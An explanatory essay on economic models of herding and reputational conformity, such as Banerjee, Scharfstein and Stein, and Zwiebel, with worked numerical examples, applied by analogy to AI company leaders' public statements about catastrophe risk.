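# Sharing-the-blame herding models and AI leaders' statements about catastrophe risk

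## Why a forecaster might copy peers

In economics, herding means acting or speaking as others did while setting aside one's own information. Economists have used the idea to explain why fund managers buy the same shares and why banks that have hidden bad loans for years all admit to them in the same few months. Some of their explanations are that a person may copy others because they seem to know more. Others involve reputation, since a professional whose position depends on looking able may follow colleagues because an error is less damaging when colleagues made the same one. This effect is called sharing the blame.

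The chief executives of the companies building the most capable AI systems depend on a reputation for good judgement, and several of them describe the danger of their own technology in similar terms. In September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was asked about "p(doom)", slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Earlier that year, Sundar Pichai of Google said he was optimistic but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Axios' *Amodei on AI* includes both remarks. Each executive may be protecting his reputation. An executive would look reckless if he alone dismissed a danger that then arrived, or foolish if he alone predicted a disaster that never came. If his peers had made the same mistake, it might be seen as an ordinary one.

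Economists built herding models to describe investors, managers and diners. Applying the results to the leaders of AI labs is an analogy, and it holds only as far as the models' assumptions about evidence, beliefs and rewards fit those leaders.

### Signals, priors and posteriors

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B, that are next to each other. Diners share the belief that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. This is their prior, the probability they hold before seeing any private evidence. Each diner then gets a signal, a piece of private evidence that may be wrong, such as a friend's recommendation. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability the diner holds after taking the signal into account. Counting cases gives the same result.

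Banerjee does not specify how reliable the recommendations are, so this example assumes they are right two times in three. Across 900 towns, each with such a pair of restaurants, A is better in 459 and B in 441. Ann, the first diner to arrive, has a friend who recommends B. The friend would correctly recommend B in 294 of the 441 towns where B is better, and wrongly recommend it in 153 of the 459 towns where A is better. Ann would therefore hear "B" in 447 towns, and B is better in 294 of those, or 66%. The recommendation raises her probability that B is better from 49% to 66%, so she goes to B.

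In another version of the story, Ann's friend recommends A, and Ann goes there. Ben arrives next, with a friend's recommendation for B, but he saw Ann walk into A and can infer what she heard. Ann would hear "A" and Ben would hear "B" in 102 towns where A is better and 98 where B is better. The two recommendations cancel, so Ben again puts the chance that A is better at 51% and goes there against his friend's advice.

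Ben would have gone to A whichever restaurant the friend recommended, so Cara, who is next in line, learns nothing from Ben's choice. Cara is therefore in the same position as Ben and goes to A whatever Cara's own friend said, as does everyone behind. In Banerjee's example, 99 of 100 diners have signals for B, but the only one with a signal for A happens to choose first and all 100 eat at A, although the pooled evidence would make it practically certain that B is better. If Ben had followed the recommendation for B, Cara would have known of one signal for each restaurant, Cara's own signal would have broken the tie, and the rest of the queue would have gone to B. Ben made no mistake given what Ben knew, but the choice left the people further back worse off, which Banerjee calls the herd externality.

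### Reputation as a payoff

The diners want only a good dinner, but a forecaster usually wants both to be right and to be thought good at forecasting. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the wish to influence what others believe about one's ability because pay or position depends on those beliefs. The standard treatment is Bengt Holmström's paper on managerial incentives, which circulated in the early 1980s. Its best-known version dates from 1999.

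In Holmström's model a manager's output in a given year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total. At the outset nobody knows the manager's ability, not even the manager, and everyone shares the same prior about it. Employers compete for managers, so next year's wage equals what they expect the manager to produce. Write m for the average ability they expected at the start, y for the output they saw, and e for the effort they assume the manager made. Their new estimate of ability is

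(1 − w) × m + w × (y − e)

where w is the weight they put on this year's evidence. If V is the variance of ability across managers and L the variance of luck, then w = V / (V + L). When the two variances are equal, w is one half, and an extra unit of output this year adds half a unit to the estimate and so to next year's wage.

The manager therefore works hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and subtract it when they judge ability, so it doesn't raise their estimate. But the manager can't stop, because employers would take the lower output as a sign of low ability. The motive weakens over time, because after many years of evidence, one more good year hardly changes the estimate. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

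This becomes a theory of forecasting if we replace effort with the choice of what to say. The forecaster's reputation is then an evaluator's updated probability that the forecaster is able, where the evaluator could be an employer, investors, staff or the public. Suppose that 50 of 100 forecasters are able and call events correctly 80% of the time, while the other 50 are right half the time. On average, 40 able forecasters and 25 others get a given call right, so one correct call raises the chance that a forecaster is able from 50% to 62%. The groups that get it wrong are 10 and 25, so one wrong call lowers the chance to 29%. If salary, funding or influence rises and falls with that percentage, a model can treat it like money, and the forecaster makes whichever statement gives the highest expected percentage.

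Wanting to look able need not make a forecaster dishonest. When there is only one forecaster and everyone will later see the outcome, the best way to look able is to be right, and following one's own signal gives the best chance of that. *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), works through this case and finds that the manager does follow the signal. The temptation to copy appears when a peer has already spoken and the evaluator can compare the two.

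### Four reasons for agreement

If several lab leaders all say that the risk of catastrophe is substantial, they may have independently drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding". Their example is a sudden rise in interest rates that leads many investors to sell shares without copying anyone. In real herding, by their definition, knowing what others did reverses the decision an investor would otherwise have made. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, likewise exclude cases where a common outside factor acts on each person separately. Shared evidence is a strong explanation of agreement among lab leaders, since their companies build similar systems by similar methods and read one another's published research.

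Ben and Cara were in an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines this as the point at which a person does best to follow those ahead, regardless of private information. For example, a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a submission, and who cannot judge its quality perfectly, has good reason to lean towards rejection too. In the paper's basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth having or not, and toss a coin when undecided. If the first two people adopt, everyone after them does too. Even when each person's private information is barely better than chance, the probability that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

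Cascades are also often wrong. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that when each signal is right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is mistaken with probability 0.434, against 0.45 for a person who ignores the crowd and uses one signal alone. The agreement of a thousand people in such a cascade is therefore only slightly better evidence than one person's signal. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, and everyone in it can work this out, a modest piece of public news may overturn it. A cascade also depends on people seeing one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. Where they can see the evidence too, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show, a long enough run of contrary signals changes what people do. This condition holds only partly for lab leaders, because their companies publish test results that anyone can weigh. But a bare "25%" gives listeners a conclusion without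 the reasoning behind it, as Ann's choice of restaurant did.

Reputational herding looks the same from outside but has a different motive. Here a speaker repeats what peers said because agreement makes the speaker look more able to an evaluator. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) introduced this model in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. Their managers ignore substantive private information when they imitate one another, which is rational for the managers but wasteful for society. Banerjee notes that diners keep the whole benefit of choosing well, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's managers gain by convincing somebody else that they are right. Ben, who thinks A is slightly more likely to be better, would therefore give the same answer in private as in public, but a reputational herder might answer differently in private.

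Banerjee notes that Scharfstein and Stein's model can produce herding with only two people, while in his model two people always do as well as their limited information allows. Only a handful of people run leading AI companies, so this is some reason to take the reputational explanation seriously as a rival to the cascade explanation, though it isn't evidence that the reputational explanation is true.

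The remaining possibility is that a forecaster benefits directly from agreeing with others, whatever anyone thinks of the forecaster's ability. Drivers, for example, benefit from using the same side of the road as everybody else. Devenow and Welch (1996) discuss bank runs in *Rational herding in financial economics*: a depositor who believes that the bank is sound may still join the queue, because the last people in it can end up with nothing. Punishing dissenters has a similar effect. Hirshleifer and Teoh reasonably class reputational herding as one kind of payoff interaction, since a good reputation is valuable, but its reward depends on an evaluator's belief about ability.

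Lab leaders could have direct payoffs of this sort. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both urged world leaders in September 2026 to cooperate on governing AI. Each may have expected governments to respond more readily to two companies than to one. Rules that bind every competitor put a company at less of a disadvantage than restraint it adopts alone. A lab leader could want such rules, and say the same thing as a rival to get them, without caring about their record as a forecaster.

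Agreement alone is not enough to tell these four explanations apart, because all of them lead to matching statements. They differ in what each speaker believed before hearing the others and what each stood to gain, and neither shows in the statements.

### Keynes on failing conventionally

The reputational explanation is much older than the models. Keynes described an investor who ignores the mood of the market and buys for the long term in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He thought that such a person serves the public interest best but gets the most criticism wherever committees, boards or banks manage the money. The long-term investor looks eccentric and rash to average opinion. Success only confirms the impression of rashness, and short-run failure, which is very likely, meets with little mercy. Keynes concluded that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better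 for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

Keynes describes boards well, but his observation doesn't explain why a sensible board would think less of someone who turned out to be right. His evaluators seem merely prejudiced, and that prejudice should be expensive, because a board without it could hire successful eccentrics cheaply.

Later economists explained herding by the evaluator's rational inference rather than by prejudice. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, which Keynes's remark helped to motivate, the evaluator uses Bayes' rule and assumes that able people tend to see the same evidence, so a forecaster who disagrees with peers looks less likely to be able. The model requires only that, for any given outcome, a manager who agreed with a peer comes off better than one who did not. This is a weaker condition than Keynes's claim that failing in company is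 better for reputation than succeeding alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that even the assumption about able people is unnecessary except in special cases. Jeffrey Zwiebel reached a related result by having employers compare managers with an industry standard, and John Graham used investment newsletters to study which forecasters are most prone to copy.

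The models also spell out a condition that Keynes could leave unstated. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the evaluator revises the managers' reputations only after everyone has seen how the investment turned out. Most investments have a visible outcome within a few years, but a forecast of catastrophe may never have one.

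## Scharfstein and Stein: being wrong in company costs less

Scharfstein and Stein's model, which answered the question Keynes had left open, circulated as an MIT working paper in 1988 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1990. They built it to explain investment, and the published abstract lists corporate investment, the stock market and decisions inside firms as its applications. Economists, mostly others, later applied it to forecasts and public statements.

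### The set-up

Two firms, each with one manager, are considering the same investment. The world is in either a high state, where the investment makes money, or a low state, where it loses money. At first, everybody agrees that the high state has probability α. Each manager then gets a private signal, which is either good or bad.

Manager A moves first and either invests or declines. Manager B sees A's choice but not A's signal, then chooses too. Afterwards everyone learns which state it was, and the managers' potential future employers (the labour market) revise their estimates of each manager's ability. Each manager cares only about being rated as highly as possible.

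Scharfstein and Stein assume that a share θ of managers are "smart" and the rest are "dumb". A smart manager gets a good signal with probability p in the high state and a lower probability q in the low state, so the signal is informative but fallible. A dumb manager gets a good signal with probability z in both states, so the signal is noise. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is smart.

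The market judges a manager by whether the choice turned out well and whether it matched the other manager's, as the blog post *Discussion* (2011) explains in its walk-through of the paper. A bad result does not prove that a manager lacks ability, because some failures have causes that no one could foresee. Suppose that every competent shipping planner sees full order books and buys more vessels, and then a war closes the main route. They would all be wrong for the same good reason. Able managers in the model likewise see, in Moreno de Barreda's phrase, "a piece of the same truth", while unable managers see unrelated noise. In the version in Moreno de Barreda's slides, two able managers always get the same signal, and the signals of any other pair are independent given the state.

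The result depends on more assumptions than this short description suggests. The table gives each of them a name.

| Assumption | What it means in the model |
|---|---|
| Common problem | A and B face the same investment, and the same state decides how it turns out for both. |
| Unknown ability | Neither the managers nor the market know who is able. Everyone starts from the same estimate, θ, for both managers. |
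| Non-informative signals | Able and unable managers are equally likely to get a good signal, so a signal alone tells its owner nothing about his or her ability. |
| Correlated signals | Able managers tend to get the same signal, even when it is wrong. |
| Fixed order | A chooses before B, and neither can wait. |
| Visible choices, hidden signals | B and the market see what a manager chose but not the evidence behind it. |
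| Two options | A manager invests or declines, with no way to express degrees of confidence. |
| Visible outcome | Everyone learns the state in the end, even if nobody invested. |
| Bayesian evaluator | The market understands the situation, waits for the outcome, and applies Bayes' rule to both choices together. |
| Reputation as the only payoff | Managers take no share of the profit or loss and want the highest expected estimate of their ability. |
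| Fixed price | A's investment does not change what B would pay or earn. |

Some of these assumptions fit investment poorly. If both managers turn a project down, people usually don't find out what it would have earned. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, note that Scharfstein and Stein departed from Holmström on this point. In Holmström's example, managers avoid investing because the result would reveal something about their ability. The fixed price is also unrealistic for shares, since A's purchase would push up the price for B. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it is unclear how much such price movements would reduce the waste from herding.

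The assumption of non-informative signals is the most technical, and the later dispute about the model turned on it. In symbols it is

z = αp + (1 − α)q

The right-hand side is the chance that an able manager gets a good signal, averaged over the two states. *Discussion* gives an example in which able managers get a good signal 80% of the time before a high state and 60% before a low one, and the states are equally likely. The average is 70%, so unable managers must also get good signals 70% of the time. If the high state had a probability of 90% instead, able managers would get good signals 78% of the time, more often than unable managers, so a good signal would be some evidence of ability. For any given p, q and z, the condition holds at only one value of α.

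### One manager alone

Moreno de Barreda's slides contain a symmetric case in which the two states are equally likely and able managers identify the low state as reliably as the high one. The calculations below use that case and assume that half of all managers are able (θ = 0.5), that able managers get the right signal 80% of the time, and that unable managers get it half the time.

These are the odds of the 100 forecasters in the previous section, so one correct choice brings a lone manager's reputation to 0.62 and one wrong choice brings it to 0.29. To see what a lone manager would do, suppose that A gets a good signal. The chance that the state is high is then 65%, which is the average of 80% for an able manager and 50% for an unable one. If A invests, the expected reputation is

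0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.50

If A declines despite the good signal, A will look right only if the state turns out to be low:

0.35 × 0.62 + 0.65 × 0.29 = 0.40

So A invests after a good signal and, by symmetry, declines after a bad one. Because A always does best by following the signal, the market can infer the signal from A's choice.

### When B disagrees with A

Suppose A has invested and B has a bad signal. Assume for now that the market expects B to be honest, which means investing after a good signal and declining after a bad one. To see what the market would conclude about B, take 1,600 pairs of managers, half in a high state and half in a low one. Both managers are able in 400 pairs, only A in 400, only B in 400, and neither in 400. The table shows how often A's signal is good, and what B's signal is in those cases.

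| | High state, both signals good | High state, A good and B bad | Low state, both signals good | Low state, A good and B bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 160 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Only A able | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Only B able | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither able | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 370 | 150 | 130 | 150 |
| Share in which B is able | 65% | 13% | 46% | 53% |

In the row where only A is able, there are 200 pairs in the high state, and A gets a good signal in 160 of them. B's signal is a coin toss, so it is good in 80 of those and bad in the other 80. The other cells are calculated the same way, except that two able managers always get the same signal, which explains the zeros.

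B has a bad signal and knows from A's choice that A's was good. This combination occurs in 150 pairs in the high state and 150 in the low state, so the two states are equally likely for B.

If B honestly declines, the market will see that B disagreed with A. It will put the chance that B is able at 13% if the state turns out high, meaning A was right and B was wrong, and at 53% if the state turns out low, meaning the reverse. B's expected reputation is halfway between these, at 33%.

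If B copies A and invests, a market that expects B to be honest will infer that B also had a good signal. B's reputation will be 0.65 if the state is high and 0.46 if it is low, which averages 0.56. B does much better by copying.

The bottom row shows the shared blame. A manager who is wrong alone ends with a reputation of 0.13, against 0.46 for one who is wrong along with A. Credit is shared too, since being right together earns 0.65 and being right alone earns only 0.53. Whether B is right or wrong, B looks better if A made the same choice. B's reputation is still higher when B is right, but B has no idea which choice is right, so B's decision depends only on the value of agreeing with A.

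A quicker way to reach the 0.33 is to count the possible pairs of managers. When their signals conflict, the managers cannot both be able. That leaves three equally likely kinds of pair, and B is able in only one of them. So when A's choice reveals a signal that conflicts with B's, B privately lowers the estimate of B's own chance of being able from a half to a third. Copying A hides this bad news, which an honest choice would reveal to the market.

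For any share θ of able managers, the same reasoning gives an honest dissenter an expected reputation of θ / (1 + θ). This depends only on the reputation the two managers started with, not on how accurate able managers are, and a manager who starts with a higher reputation loses more by dissenting. If 90% of managers are able, contradicting A lowers B's expected reputation from 0.90 to 0.47, whereas if 10% are able, it falls from 0.10 to 0.09. In the model, then, the most respected experts have the most to lose by disagreeing in public.

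In the table, B gets 0.46 for being wrong with A and 0.53 for being right alone, so Keynes's stronger claim, that it is better to fail in company than to succeed alone, does not hold. But this depends on how often able managers are right. If they are right only 60% of the time, B gets 0.57 for being wrong with A and 0.40 for being right alone, and the claim holds. The two figures are equal, at 0.50, when able managers are right 75% of the time. The harder the subject, the less credit B gets for being right alone, because even an able person's success is largely luck.

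If able managers' signals are independent, however, the market judges B only on B's own record, putting the probability that B is able at 0.62 after a correct choice and 0.29 after a wrong one. B, who still thinks the states equally likely, can expect 0.45 from either declining or investing, and so may as well be honest. The figure is below 0.50 because A is right 65% of the time, so a signal that contradicts A's is weak evidence that B is not able. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires able managers' errors to be at least partly correlated.

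### What the market believes in the end

B gets 0.56 from copying only by deceiving a market that expects honesty. A Bayesian evaluator can do the same calculation as B and knows that B would invest with either signal, so it infers nothing from B's choice.

In the equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing behaviour given what the others do and believe, A follows A's own signal and B copies A. B's reputation stays at 0.50 whether the investment succeeds or fails, because B's choice reveals nothing. B has no reason to deviate. If B declined to invest, the market would see a choice it had thought would never occur and would naturally infer that B had a contrary signal, which would lower B's expected reputation to 0.33 again.

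In equilibrium, then, A and B do not exactly share the blame. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that B's imitation also gives A cover, but in this example it gives none. If the investment fails, A's reputation falls to 0.29, as it would if A had been alone, because the market knows that B would have followed A anyway. B's reputation does not fall at all. Honesty is impossible to sustain because being wrong in company would hurt B's reputation less than being wrong alone, and the penalty for dissent then keeps B imitating A.

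Copying A does not raise B's reputation on average. An honest B would agree with A five times in eight and have an average reputation of 0.60 afterwards, and would disagree three times in eight and have 0.33. The overall average is 0.50, which is what B gets by copying every time. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* makes the general point that if the payoff rises in a straight line with reputation, nobody benefits on average from the loss of information. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe conformity as a way to keep a manager's ability uncertain. That uncertainty is useful only to a manager who dislikes risk, such as one who would lose the job if their reputation dropped below 0.40.

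The owners of B's firm may lose money, however. Suppose the investment earns $1 million in the high state and loses $1.5 million in the low state. With only A's good signal to go on, the expected profit is 0.65 × $1 million minus 0.35 × $1.5 million, or $125,000, so A is right to invest. Once B's bad signal cancels A's good one, the expected loss is $250,000. B's employer would decline if it knew both signals, but B invests. If the profit were larger than the loss, the owners would instead lose out when B turned down good projects because A had.

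The problem gets worse with more managers. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe several managers choosing in turn. Each manager after A imitates A, so the later managers' own signals, good or bad, never become public. A hundred managers who all invest are right 65% of the time, as often as A alone.

### Does herding need correlated signals?

In their 2000 comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen accepted that managers with correlated signals herd, but argued that herding does not require the correlation. Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 conclusion that it does rested on the tie at 0.45, which occurs only because the non-informativeness condition holds. In the symmetric example, that condition holds only when the two states are equally likely.

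For example, suppose the signals remain independent and the high state has a probability of 60%. A still follows A's own signal, as A would for any probability from 35% to 65% under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula. Now suppose that A invests and B's signal is bad. The two signals cancel, so B again puts the probability of the high state at 60%. Investing gives B an expected reputation of 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.29, or about 0.48, and declining gives 0.42. B therefore copies A, even though able managers' errors are independent.

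This works like the informational cascade in the restaurant queue, except that B cares about reputation rather than dinner. B wants to make the choice that is more likely to be right, because it is more likely to make a manager look able, and A's choice has shifted the odds against B's own signal. Correlation gives B another reason to follow A, which Ottaviani and Sørensen compare to the direct payoff people get from doing what others do.

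They gave further reasons for thinking the condition unimportant. It restricts the starting odds to a single value without any economic justification. It also cannot hold for B if it holds for A. Once A has invested, B puts the chance of a high state at 65%. At those odds an able manager would get a good signal 59% of the time and an unable one 50%, so B's signal is informative about B's ability. Finally, they gave an example in which managers sometimes get a blank signal instead of a good or bad one. In this example the condition holds for A and the signals are independent, but B still disregards private information as long as blanks are not too common.

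Ottaviani and Sørensen regarded this as a strength of the theory, which can explain why security analysts' errors are correlated in practice without assuming that able analysts share some source of bad luck. Their finding also makes reputational herding harder to rule out, because proof that forecasters had independent evidence would not show that they spoke independently.

Scharfstein and Stein (2000) published a two-page reply in the same issue of the journal. They defined herding strongly, as cases where "B always ignores his own information and follows agent A." The example with odds of 60% does not meet this definition, because B copies A only when A invests. If A declines and B has a good signal, B again puts the odds at 60% and does best by honestly investing. With correlated signals and even odds, B copies A whatever A does. The 2000 comment had conceded that correlation produces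 a stronger form of herding in the two-signal model.

In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen give a different example that meets the strong definition. Signals are independent and the two states are equally likely, but a signal can now have any strength between strongly bad and strongly good. The average manager's ability is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that signals are pure noise. After A reports the high state, B starts from a 62.5% probability of the high state. At that ability, B can say something informative only when the starting probability is between about 49.3% and 50.7%, so B follows A. B also follows A if A reports the low state. The example satisfies the non-informativeness condition with independent signals, so the case for correlation as a general requirement is weak even on Scharfstein and Stein's own definition.

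Correlation still matters in some situations, such as when managers already have a fairly good idea of their own ability, which can lead them to make different choices. It can also matter when A and B face unrelated problems. B then learns nothing about B's own problem from A's choice, and would have reason to care about that choice only if able managers' signals were correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt that they would be.

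Herding is most striking when some signals are conclusive. With independent signals, a manager who has proof that the others are wrong will say so, and the group eventually learns the truth. With correlated signals, the manager may side with the others instead. Suppose that half of managers are able, that able managers receive proof of the true state 20% of the time and unable managers 15% of the time, and that A has backed the high state. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition, B will side with A even with proof that A is wrong, and even though the outcome will soon expose them both. The market knows that two able managers would not have disagreed, and it gives B little credit for the proof because unable managers get it nearly as often. If unable managers got it only 5% of the time, B would speak up.

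### From investments to statements

Scharfstein and Stein wrote about investment, but the managers in their model share neither the profit nor the loss. As Ottaviani and Sørensen observed in 2000, an investment in the model is formally what economists call cheap talk, a message to the market that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Reading "invest" as "say that the high state is coming" leaves the mathematics unchanged, and the model may suit forecasts better than investments.

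Real managers often do have a financial stake. Suppose B receives 5% of any profit or loss on the project where conflicting signals imply an average loss of $250,000. Copying A then costs B $12,500 on average, but it raises B's expected reputation from 0.33 to 0.56 if the market expects honesty. B will decline honestly only if those 22 points are worth less than $12,500, which means that going from certainly unable to certainly able must be worth less than about $56,000. For most senior managers it is surely worth more, but a large enough share of the profit would make B honest. Someone who only states an opinion has no such share. *Professional Advice* includes a version in which forecasters care about accuracy as well as reputation. Forecasters who care only about accuracy tell the truth, but any weight on reputation prevents complete honesty.

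When a statement doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff, the audience must also agree on what it means for it to be informative. Otherwise, "invest" could just as well signal bad news. Moreno de Barreda notes that B might always do the opposite of A, which would be as uninformative as always copying A. There is also always an equilibrium in which the audience expects uninformative statements and the speaker has no reason to make any other kind. Scharfstein and Stein avoided these cases by assuming that choices have the meaning most useful to the firm's owners.

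A speaker can give a probability or a range, or describe a worry at length, but Ottaviani and Sørensen found that this freedom mostly does not reveal evidence that a choice between investing and declining would hide. In their 2002 model an expert can say anything, yet at most two different messages survive in equilibrium. Suppose the audience took every statement at face value. An expert with a strong signal would then tone it down, because being strongly wrong harms a reputation more than being strongly right helps it. The audience would allow for this, the expert would adjust again, and in the end the expert's statements would convey only the direction of the evidence. The limit of two messages depends on their assumptions about signals, and they give a slightly different model with three. But some detail is lost in general, because complete honesty about the strength of one's evidence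 is impossible except in degenerate cases.

When an event is unlikely, a forecast may not even show which way the forecaster's private evidence points. Suppose everyone gives a disaster a probability of 10%, and a forecaster with the 62% and 29% reputations used above has a signal that it is coming. The signal raises the forecaster's own estimate to only 17%. If the audience expects honesty, predicting the disaster gives an expected reputation of 0.34 and predicting none gives 0.56, so the forecaster predicts none, as would anyone else with that signal. In the two-state version of the 2002 model, no expert can speak credibly when the shared probability is below one third or above two thirds, however good the expert's reputation. If the public shared Amodei's estimate of 25%, a lab leader who cared only about looking able could say nothing informative about whether things will go really badly.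 This result applies to a lone speaker with no peer to copy, and a direct interest in being accurate would weaken it.

The theory predicts that forecasters who shade their statements in this way leave out some of their private evidence. Their published forecasts would use public information properly, but their private notes would still help to predict the outcome. Outsiders could test this if they had the right documents. Ottaviani and Sørensen set out the test as a regression, but add that researchers rarely get access to forecasters' private information. They also expect forecasters with similar evidence to cluster around one or two positions, and their errors to be too similar.

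Both the 1990 and the 2002 models assume that what a person says does not affect the state of the world. This is reasonable for a manager at a small firm or an analyst who forecasts a company's earnings. It is less reasonable for the head of an AI company, whose warning may lead that company or a government to take precautions that prevent the harm. If the harm then never comes, the market in Scharfstein and Stein's model would lower its opinion of the forecaster, even though the warning was justified when it was given.

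## Zwiebel: average managers stay with the industry standard

Scharfstein and Stein assumed that managers know no more about their own ability than the market does. Managers often do know more, because they remember which successes were luck and which decisions a colleague rescued, while future employers see only the results. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, gave managers this private knowledge and asked why firms stick to established practices when better ones are available. In his model, most managers may refuse an innovation that is better than the industry standard. Very able and very weak managers are more likely to adopt it than average ones.

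"Superior" here means that the innovation is at least as likely as the standard project to reach any given target. Economists say that the innovation stochastically dominates the standard. Even a risk-averse owner has no reason to prefer the standard project.

### What a comparison with peers removes

Suppose twenty managers run ordinary supermarkets and Dana converts a store into a warehouse club. In a recession, sales fall by 9% at a typical ordinary supermarket but only 5% at the one Eli runs. The recession hit every ordinary store, so Eli's employer can subtract the typical loss and conclude that Eli did about four points better than most. Sales at Dana's store also fall by 5%, but nobody knows how badly a recession hurts warehouse clubs, so Dana may have done brilliantly or poorly.

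Economists call this relative evaluation, which means judging people against peers who faced the same conditions. The comparison removes the effect of the recession, a common shock, from Eli's record but not from Dana's. Zwiebel's managers therefore give up an accurate benchmark when they innovate.

This loss would not matter to a manager whose pay rose linearly with measured performance, because a blurred measurement would be too generous as often as too harsh. Zwiebel assumes instead that pay drops abruptly when performance falls below a cutoff. Hirshleifer and Teoh suggest that the risk of dismissal could have this effect. A manager who is dismissed loses the same job whether performance was slightly or far below the cutoff. The value of an accurate benchmark then depends on which side of the cutoff the manager expects to land.

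### Three managers and a dismissal line

The following example is simplified, and its numbers are not Zwiebel's. A manager's result is the sum of ability, luck and a shock that affects everyone on the same project. Luck follows a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the shock has a spread of about 1.7. Their combined spread is 2, because the squares of the spreads add up. The spreads are the same for the industry standard and the innovation, but the innovation adds 0.5 to the result, so it is clearly better.

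The employer removes the shock by comparing managers on the standard project with one another, which reduces the spread of their measured results to 1. An innovator has no peers to compare with, so the spread of the innovator's measured results stays at 2. The employer dismisses anyone whose measured result is below 0.

| Manager's ability | Dismissal risk on the standard | Dismissal risk on the innovation | Change in percentage points |
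|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 60% | −24 |
| 1 | 16% | 23% | +7 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4% | +4 |

The manager with ability 1 expects a result of 1 on the standard, which is one spread above the line, and falls below the line 16% of the time. The innovation has a higher expected result of 1.5, but it is riskier for this manager. Its expected result is only three quarters of a spread above the line, so the chance of falling below is 23%. The manager with ability −1 will almost certainly fail an accurate test but has a fair chance of surviving a noisy one by luck.

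If managers cared only about keeping their jobs, everyone with ability above 0.5 would choose the standard, including the manager with ability 3. But managers usually also gain from a better result, for example through a bonus or a promotion. Suppose each manager values the job at $2 million and innovating brings an extra $100,000. The added risk of losing the job costs the manager with ability 1 about $136,000, so this manager stays with the standard. It costs the manager with ability 3 about $77,000, so this one innovates. The manager with ability −1 would innovate even without the extra money.

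With the same reward, everyone with an ability between about 0.8 and 2.7 conforms. If abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 64% of managers. Another 25% innovate because they are weak, and 11% because they are strong. If nothing else is known about a manager who innovates, that manager is therefore more than twice as likely to be weak as strong. If the reward is above about $184,000, everybody innovates, because no manager's added risk costs more than that.

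### How a careful employer reads a blurred result

The employer in this example applies the same line to both projects, but a Bayesian employer would give a noisier result less weight. Hermalin and Weisbach's *Assessing Managerial Ability* (2017) discusses a version of Holmström's model in which managers dislike risk and do not know their own ability, and the market can see how risky each project is. These managers choose the noisiest project available, whatever its expected return, because the market learns little from a noisy result and their reputations stay close to where they started.

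The same reasoning could undermine the example. Suppose the employer starts from the average ability of 1.5 and dismisses anyone whose estimated ability falls below 0.75, which is the estimate after a result of 0 on the standard. Holmström's formula gives a standard result a weight of one half and an innovator's result one fifth. The employer would therefore dismiss an innovator only if the result, after subtracting the 0.5 that the innovation adds, was below −2.25. The manager with ability 1 would then have a 5% risk of dismissal with the innovation and 16% with the standard, and would innovate.

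But the employer can also learn from the choice of project. With the $100,000 reward, innovators have an average ability of 1.1, compared with 1.7 for managers who conform, and innovators' abilities vary more. The employer should therefore start with a lower estimate of an innovator's ability and give the result more weight. A rough calculation puts the dismissal line for innovators back at about 0. Managers would adjust to any new line, and the example does not cover where that process ends. It does show that whether average managers conform depends on managers knowing their own ability and on the market knowing that they do.

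### Two different reasons to conform

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager conforms because disagreement is itself evidence of low ability, and would sometimes rather fail with others than succeed alone. In Zwiebel's model, disagreement hurts a manager only by making the result harder to interpret. A better result always helps, whichever project produced it, so Zwiebel's managers never prefer failing with others to succeeding alone.

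The models also differ in what is wasted. Manager B, who copied A, discarded a private signal that might have improved the decision, so sharing information among managers would help. Zwiebel's average manager may already know which project is better, as may everyone else, and the firm still doesn't get that project. Sharing information would do nothing there, but a higher reward for success would help, as would a promise not to dismiss people after one bad year.

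The two models make different but compatible predictions about who conforms. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers with better reputations lose more by dissenting honestly, whereas Zwiebel expects very able managers to break away from the standard. The first prediction depends on what the market believes about a manager's ability, and the second on what the manager knows about it. Both models therefore give an excellent but unknown manager reason to deviate.

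Later theorists disagree about the effects of a high reputation. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe or a risky course to a client. If the client takes the safe course, nobody learns whether the risky one would have worked, and the expert's reputation doesn't change. The expert therefore recommends the risky course only when confident enough of success to justify risking the reputational damage of a visible failure.

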